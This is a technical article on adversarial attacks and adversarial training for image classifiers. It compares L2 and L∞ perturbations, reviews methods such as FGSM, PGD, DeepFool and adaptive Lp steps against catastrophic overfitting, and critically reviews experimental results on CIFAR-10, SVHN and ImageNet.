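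For negative examples, the standard solution has an L2 distance of 0.957 and an L∞ distance of 0.243, so the classifier that uses only the first feature is better in both norms. Standard gradient descent starting from zero cannot find that classifier, because it always produces weights that are a combination of the training examples, and no such combination uses only the first feature.

L2 adversarial training doesn't find it either. Khoury proves that the adversarial squared error has a single minimum for almost every perturbation budget, so any reasonable training method reaches the same solution. Khoury also proves that this solution is again a combination of the training examples. With 60 positive and 40 negative examples, the adversarial solution is identical to the standard one up to a budget of about 0.82.

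L∞ adversarial training, which Khoury left for future work, does better with the logistic loss. If the training margins are averaged so that each class counts for half, the second and third features cancel out, and each unique feature contributes at most 1/(2n₋) times its absolute weight. When the budget ε is larger than 1/(2n₋), the attack subtracts more through each unique feature than that feature adds to the average. The smallest margin after the attack is therefore at most 1 − ε for any weight vector of length 1, and only the vector that uses the first feature alone reaches this value. With 40 negative examples, this holds for any budget between 0.0125 and 1. Feng and Paudice's 2026 theorem then implies that gradient descent on the L∞ adversarial loss converges in direction to the classifier that uses only the first feature, although convergence may be very slow.

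## Experiments with neural networks

A neural network's score is not a linear function of its input, so the exact formulas for linear classifiers do not apply. But a smooth function is nearly linear close to a given input, so an attacker can apply the formulas to the linear approximation there. The distance over which this approximation holds determines how much of the contrast between L2 and L∞ remains.

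### Turning the formulas into steps

Let ℓ(x) be the network's loss at input x, with the weights and label fixed, and let g be the gradient of ℓ with respect to x. For a small perturbation,

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + g·δ.

The right-hand side is linear in δ, so the fixed-budget formulas apply with g in place of −yw:

- L∞: δ = ε sign(g).
- L2: δ = εg/‖g‖₂.

The L∞ step is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. The L2 step is the normalised gradient step. For a linear classifier with the logistic loss, the loss gradient g is a positive multiple of −yw, so each step gives the exact attack.

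If the loss has curvature of at most H in every direction, its linear approximation is wrong by at most ½H‖δ‖₂² for a perturbation δ. An L2 attack has length ε, but a corner of the L∞ cube is ε√d from the centre. Images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, have d = 3,072. With ε = 8/255, a common budget, a corner is therefore 1.74 from the original image in L2 distance, or 55 times the radius of an L2 ball with the same ε. FGSM moves to a corner, so it works well only if the linear approximation holds over this much longer distance.

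Projected gradient descent (PGD) reduces this error by taking several smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each. Under L∞, each step adds a multiple of sign(g) to the perturbation and clips each of its coordinates to [−ε, ε]. Under L2, PGD shortens the perturbation to length ε whenever its length exceeds ε.

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed in 2016, uses the same idea to look for the smallest L2 perturbation. For a network with two classes and score f, it moves from x to

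x − f(x)∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖₂²,

which is the nearest point on the boundary of the linear approximation. It then makes a new approximation there and repeats the step until the label changes. With a linear classifier, one step reaches the boundary exactly.

For example, let f(z) = z₁² − z₂ and x = (2, 0). DeepFool's first step goes to (1.059, 0.235) and lowers the score from 4 to 0.886. Three more steps reach (0.660, 0.436), where the score is almost zero. The total perturbation has length 1.409, about 4% more than the distance of 1.358 from x to the nearest boundary point, (0.835, 0.697). It is longer than necessary because each step takes the shortest route from the current point rather than from x. FAB helps limit this drift by also projecting from the original input.

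### When the L2 attack still moves continuously

On a linear classifier, the L2 attack moves continuously with the weights because its direction is that of a single vector, −yw. On a network, the gradient differs from point to point. If the best L2 attack lies on the surface of the ball and the gradient there is not zero, the attack points along the gradient at the attacked input:

δ = ε∇ℓ(x + δ)/‖∇ℓ(x + δ)‖₂.

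The unknown δ appears on both sides. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, solve the equation by repeated substitution. Starting from δ = 0, the first substitution gives the normalised gradient step. Let G be the length of the gradient at x, and let H be the largest curvature anywhere in the ball. They prove that if

2εH < G,

the equation has exactly one solution and repeated substitution converges to it.

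Their proof assumes that the loss is convex in the ball, which puts its maximum on the surface. The condition already guarantees this location without convexity. The gradient inside the ball differs from its value at x by at most εH, which is less than G/2, so it is never zero and the loss has no maximum strictly inside.

The best L2 attack is therefore unique, and by Berge's theorem it is continuous in the weights. A short calculation also bounds how fast it moves. Let w now stand for all the network's weights. Suppose that the condition holds for both w and w′, with the same G and H, and that changing w to w′ changes the input gradient by at most B‖w − w′‖₂ at every point in the ball. All the gradients there have length at least G − εH. By the projection argument used for linear classifiers, the directions of two such gradients differ by at most the distance between the gradients divided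 by G − εH. Applied to the equations for the two attacks, this gives

‖δ − δ′‖₂ ≤ ε(H‖δ − δ′‖₂ + B‖w − w′‖₂)/(G − εH),

and rearranging gives

‖δ − δ′‖₂ ≤ εB‖w − w′‖₂/(G − 2εH).

For a linear classifier, we can replace the loss with the negative score margin, which has the same worst attack. Then H = 0, B = 1 and G = w_min, and the bound becomes ε/w_min, the Lipschitz constant from the linear case. The L2 result therefore extends to networks whose loss is steep at x and not too curved nearby.

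No such bound holds under L∞, where a coordinate of the attack can reverse whenever the corresponding slope crosses zero. The curvature of the loss determines whether the coordinate jumps or changes continuously. Suppose that the loss depends on coordinate i only through tδᵢ + ½kδᵢ², where the slope t changes with the weights and k is the curvature. If k is zero or positive, the loss is largest at δᵢ = ε for positive t and at δᵢ = −ε for negative t, so δᵢ jumps by 2ε when t changes sign. If k is negative, the loss is largest at δᵢ = t/|k|, clipped to [−ε, ε], so δᵢ moves continuously from one side of the cube to the other as t changes.

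Mehouachi and Jabari plot the loss around some CIFAR-10 training images after one and ten epochs of training (an epoch is one pass through the data). By the tenth epoch, the loss curves upward around these images. If this is typical, the L∞ jump should remain common in trained networks, although we cannot tell from a few plots how common.

### Two lemmas about local attacks

Kanai and colleagues approach the same question through local maxima of the loss. Their Lemma 4 covers an attack strictly inside the ball. At such a maximum, the gradient with respect to the input is zero. A small change h in the weights alters the gradient by at most B‖h‖₂, so the attack has to move to where the gradient is zero again. If the loss curves downward by at least c in every direction, moving the attack a short distance s changes the gradient by at least about cs. The attack therefore moves by at most

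(B/c)‖h‖₂.

The implicit function theorem makes this argument rigorous for weights close enough to the starting point. The shape of the ball does not matter because the attack lies strictly inside it.

Lemma 5 covers an attack on the surface of an L2 ball, where the gradient is nonzero and points straight out of the ball. Kanai and colleagues add an unknown μ, equal to the length of the gradient at the attack, and combine the second derivatives of the loss and the norm in a single matrix. If every singular value of this matrix is at least c, small changes in the weights again move the attack by at most (B/c)‖h‖₂.

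The condition compares two effects of moving the attack a short distance s along the sphere. The move shifts the attack back by about s²/(2ε) along the gradient direction, which lowers the loss by about μs²/(2ε). If the loss has curvature k along the surface, the move also raises it by ks²/2. The attack is therefore a strict local maximum if k < μ/ε in every direction along the surface. The loss can be flat or even curve upward, because the sphere's curvature can compensate. The L∞ ball is a cube, whose flat sides cannot compensate in this way, and the lemma does not cover it.

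The statement of Lemma 5 also requires the matrix to have a positive determinant, as a test for a maximum. This test is correct for two inputs, but with an odd number of inputs, the determinant at a strict maximum of this kind is negative. The proof is unaffected because it only requires the determinant to be nonzero.

Neither lemma covers a switch from one local maximum to another. Kanai and colleagues acknowledge that such a switch can make the loss non-smooth even under L2. For example, suppose the loss on a disc of radius ε is tδ₁ + ½δ₁². The best attack is (ε, 0) when t is positive and (−ε, 0) when t is negative, so it jumps across the disc at t = 0. Lemma 5 applies to each attack separately. The point (ε, 0) remains a local maximum until t falls to −ε, so an attacker who followed it would not notice the switch at t = 0. The condition 2εH < G rules out this kind of switch, but it fails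 here whenever |t| is at most 2ε.

In practice, training uses PGD instead of computing the true maximum. L∞ PGD is discontinuous because each step uses the sign function. Kanai and colleagues conjecture that PGD makes the L∞ loss non-smooth because its projection onto the cube is discontinuous, but that projection clips each coordinate, which is continuous.

### Plots of the loss with two weights

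Kanai and colleagues plot the adversarial loss for x = (−1, 1), y = +1 and ε = 0.6, with each weight between −2 and 2. For the linear classifier, the loss has kinks at the origin under L2 and along both axes under L∞, consistent with the proofs.

Kanai and colleagues then make the model nonlinear by passing w·x through the swish function, u/(1 + e^(−u)), which dips slightly below zero as u becomes negative and returns towards zero as u decreases further. With PGD attacks, the L2 loss is smooth over a larger area than the L∞ loss. The L∞ loss is also smooth in a region with w₁ > 1 and w₂ < −1, which they explain using Lemma 4, because attacks there can lie inside the cube.

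That region is a poor illustration because neither weight changes sign in it and the linear classifier's L∞ loss is smooth there too. Lemma 4 doesn't apply either, because it requires the loss to curve downward in every direction. The model's output depends on the input only through w·x, so the loss is flat in the direction perpendicular to w.

The nonlinear model does remove some kinks, for a simpler reason. Swish reaches its minimum of −0.278 at u = −1.278. If the attacker can bring u to that value, the adversarial loss is 0.842 whatever the weights are. Under L∞, this is possible when

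|w·x + 1.278| ≤ 0.6‖w‖₁.

On the line w₂ = 0, this holds for every w₁ from 0.80 to the edge of the plot. The loss is constant on both sides of that part of the line, so the kink disappears there. The kink remains where w₁ is negative because the attack there still ends at a corner. However, the smooth region doesn't help training because the gradient with respect to the weights is zero throughout its interior.

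### The EntropySGD trials

To deal with kinks in the loss, Kanai and colleagues use EntropySGD, a training method that Chaudhari and colleagues had developed for ordinary training. It replaces the loss L(w) with

−log ∫ exp(−L(w′) − (γ/2)‖w − w′‖₂²) dw′,

which combines the losses at all weights w′ and gives more influence to those near w. The constant γ controls how quickly this influence falls with distance. The second-derivative matrix of the new loss is γI − γ²Σ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the nearby weights under the same weighting. Kanai and colleagues prove that Σ is finite for any non-negative loss, even one with kinks, so the new loss is smooth on any bounded set of weights. In their plots for the linear classifier, it looks almost equally smooth for L2 and L∞ attacks.

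The next experiments used two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet-34-10, trained against ten-step L∞ PGD attacks with ε = 8/255. The table gives the average robust accuracy over three training runs. AutoAttack is a demanding combination of several attacks. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Data and network | Attack used in testing | Usual gradient descent | EntropySGD |
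|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | AutoAttack | 51.9% | 53.3% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | PGD, 20 steps | 53.1% | 59.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | PGD, 20 steps | 27.7% | 28.7% |

Some networks were also trained with adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the weights as well as the inputs. With this added, EntropySGD gained 1.5 points on the larger CIFAR-10 network, about the same as before, but only 0.6 points on the smaller CIFAR-10 network and on SVHN, and nothing on CIFAR-100.

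These trials do not show that L∞ kinks hindered training. If the kinks did hinder it, EntropySGD should help less in otherwise identical training against L2 attacks, but every network in the main paper and its supplement was trained against L∞ attacks. L2 attacks appear only in the two-weight plots. EntropySGD could also help for unrelated reasons, since Chaudhari and colleagues designed it to find flat regions of the loss that generalise well. Kanai and colleagues found that it did not necessarily flatten the adversarial loss around the trained weights, and they could not evaluate the smoothed loss for full-size networks because this required too much computation. They also used robust accuracy on the test images to decide when to stop training, which somewhat inflates the scores for both methods.

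### Do iterated L∞ attacks end at corners?

PGD could in principle stop anywhere in the cube. Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019) report in *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack* that Moon and colleagues (2019) found PGD's perturbations mainly at the corners.

The step rule accounts for much of PGD's tendency to end at corners of the cube. In Kanai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 training, each step moves a coordinate by 2/255, and the range from −ε to ε is 16/255 wide. A coordinate whose slope keeps the same sign therefore reaches the end of its range within eight of the ten steps, wherever it starts and however small the slope is. A coordinate whose slope changes sign can stop in between. PGD's tendency to end at corners suggests that most slopes keep their sign within the cube. If a slope keeps its sign throughout the cube, the worst attack also has that coordinate at −ε or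 ε. But a PGD attack that ends at a corner may not be the worst one.

Moon and colleagues used the finding to search the corners in a black-box setting, where the attacker sees the network's output scores but not its weights or gradients. Meunier and colleagues replaced this combinatorial search with evolution strategies, which make random changes and favour those that increase the loss. One version adjusts the probability that each coordinate is +ε rather than −ε. Another searches the whole cube by writing the perturbation as ε tanh(τ), with no limit on τ. Their best attack fooled the InceptionV3 network on 99.2% of the ImageNet photographs it had classified correctly. The attack needed 630 queries on average, 90 fewer than the best earlier method.

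These attacks give every pixel in a small square tile the same change, which leaves fewer values to search. Meunier and colleagues found that even a single random tiled pattern can fool a network. The linear case suggests why. If neighbouring pixels have equal weights, using tiles of k pixels makes the typical effect of random noise √k times as large, because the changes within a tile no longer cancel.

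Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, estimate how common successful attacks are. For L∞, they pick a random corner and a random order of the coordinates, then find how many coordinates, taken in that order, the attacker must be free to change for an attack to succeed. The average of this number is the adversarial sparsity, which is higher when successful attacks are rarer. For L2, they pick a random direction and measure the smallest angle the attacker must turn from it to succeed. They estimate both quantities with restricted PGD attacks, usually from 100 random starting points.

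They justify looking only at corners by noting that strong attacks such as PGD nearly always use their full budget. Under L2, using the full budget puts the perturbation on the sphere. Under L∞, a perturbation uses its full budget as soon as one coordinate reaches ±ε, which puts it on a face of the cube but not necessarily at a corner. The restriction to corners therefore depends on Moon and colleagues' stronger observation.

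For a linear classifier with many inputs, both measures follow from the distance to the boundary. Let ρ be that distance divided by ε, in the norm that limits the attack, and suppose that ρ is below 1. Under L∞, a random corner barely changes the score unless a few weights dominate. An attacker who can set a random fraction of the coordinates achieves about the same fraction of the maximum change, so the sparsity is about ρd, where d is the number of inputs. Under L2, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the weight vector w, so the required angle is about arcsin ρ. If ε is twice the distance, the attacker must control about half the coordinates under L∞ or turn the perturbation by about 30 degrees under L2.

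In neural networks, the number of successful perturbations can vary independently of the distance to the nearest one. Olivier and Raj found that models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not always have far fewer successful perturbations. They also found that data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images, made successful perturbations rarer even without adversarial training, but not rare enough to raise robust accuracy.

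### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training with PGD is slow because every step of the attack requires another gradient. Training with FGSM needs only one attack step, but it can fail suddenly through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network stays accurate against FGSM while its accuracy against PGD falls to almost zero.

Mehouachi and Jabari noticed that catastrophic overfitting happens mainly under L∞. In their example, a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 with L∞ attacks of size 8/255 collapsed against 50-step PGD, while one trained with L2 attacks of size 32/255 remained stable. But the L∞ attack has an L2 length of 1.74, about 14 times that of the L2 attack, so the L2 network may have been stable because its attacks were much weaker.

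The same problem affects their experiments with fixed values of p, in which the budget stays at 8/255 while the norm changes. Setting p to 2 or 4 prevented the collapse but gave only 20–40% accuracy against L∞ PGD. On CIFAR-10, training remained stable up to a p of about 16 to 32, while on CIFAR-100 it already failed at 16. An Lp attack with budget ε has an L2 length of at most εd^(1/2 − 1/p). For CIFAR images, this limit is 0.23 at p = 4, 1.05 at p = 16 and 1.74 under L∞. Lowering p therefore shortens the attack as well as changing its direction, and shortening alone can prevent the collapse, as halving ε to 4/255 did for FGSM on CIFAR-10.

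### Choosing p from the gradient

Mehouachi and Jabari attribute catastrophic overfitting to gradients concentrated in a few coordinates. They measure concentration with a participation ratio, a quantity adapted from quantum mechanics:

PR₁ = (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)².

PR₁ is the square of the ratio of the L2 distance to the L∞ distance for a linear classifier, with the gradient g in place of w. As before, the angle θ between the L2 and L∞ steps satisfies cos θ = √(PR₁/d) when no coordinate is zero, so the angle is wide when the gradient is concentrated in a few coordinates. In the CIFAR-10 run, PR₁ fell sharply as the collapse began. This fits the proposed explanation, but it doesn't show which change caused the other.

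They prove that the angle between the L2 and Lp steps never decreases as p rises. Their method therefore chooses p separately for each image to make the angle slightly smaller than θ. With 1/p + 1/q = 1, it sets

q = 1 + (cos((1 − β)θ)/cos θ − 1)/E.

Here β is the fraction by which the angle should shrink. The entropy gap E is the average of log|gᵢ| weighted by |gᵢ|, minus the unweighted average. The formula comes from an approximation for q close to 1, so the angle may shrink by a different fraction than β.

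For a gradient with many independent Gaussian coordinates, θ is about 37 degrees and E is log 2, or 0.69. The formula then gives p ≈ 143 for the main CIFAR-10 trials, which use β = 0.01, and p ≈ 16 for the CIFAR-100 trials, which use β = 0.1. With 3,072 inputs, the resulting attacks are about 94% and 59% as long as FGSM's.

At p = 143, restoring continuity makes little practical difference. A coordinate whose slope is 1% as large as another's still moves 97% as far, so when a small slope changes sign, the attack changes almost as much as FGSM does. At p = 16, the shorter steps could account for much of the benefit. Real gradients may be more concentrated than Gaussian ones, especially near a collapse, and the selected p may then be lower. A trial that shortened FGSM steps to the same length would help separate the effects of length and direction.

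The table gives robust accuracy against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10, averaged over three runs. RS-FGSM and N-FGSM are earlier methods that add random noise before the attack step.

| Budget | FGSM | RS-FGSM | N-FGSM | Adaptive Lp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 61.6% | 54.9% | 59.8% | 62.1% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 35.8% | 41.7% | 42.4% |
| 16/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.5% | 25.9% |

The advantage over N-FGSM at 8/255 is only 0.8 points, which could be due to chance, given three runs each and standard deviations of about 0.5 points. Some baselines are also unstable. Mehouachi and Jabari report 0% accuracy for RS-FGSM at the same budget against 50-step PGD, normally a weaker test than AutoAttack, so the PGD and AutoAttack results almost certainly come from different training runs. On ImageNet at 6/255, the adaptive method reached 19.8% against PGD, compared with 17.1% for N-FGSM and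 0.08% for FGSM.

Mehouachi and Jabari also tested the method with the code and rules of the FastAT Benchmark, which Pan and Yao published in 2026 to compare fast training methods. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, it reached 46.8% accuracy against AutoAttack, compared with the benchmark's 37.3% for FGSM training. Training took only 2% longer. Adding a noisy start and a penalty for inconsistent outputs raised the accuracy to 49.6%, close to the 50.1% of the best single-step method. The method's inventors ran these tests, so the results are not an independent replication.

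With the same two additions, FGSM collapsed in one of three runs but averaged 49.3% in the other two, almost the same as the adaptive method. The Lp step therefore seems to make training more stable without making a successfully trained network much more robust. It also lost about three percentage points less accuracy on unaltered images.

The method does not always prevent catastrophic overfitting. Under the benchmark's rules on CIFAR-100, the adaptive step without the additions collapsed late in training at β = 0.04. Its reported score of 24.3% comes from a version of the network saved before the collapse. Mehouachi and Jabari recommend a larger β for that dataset, which would move the attack further from a corner of the cube and shorten it.
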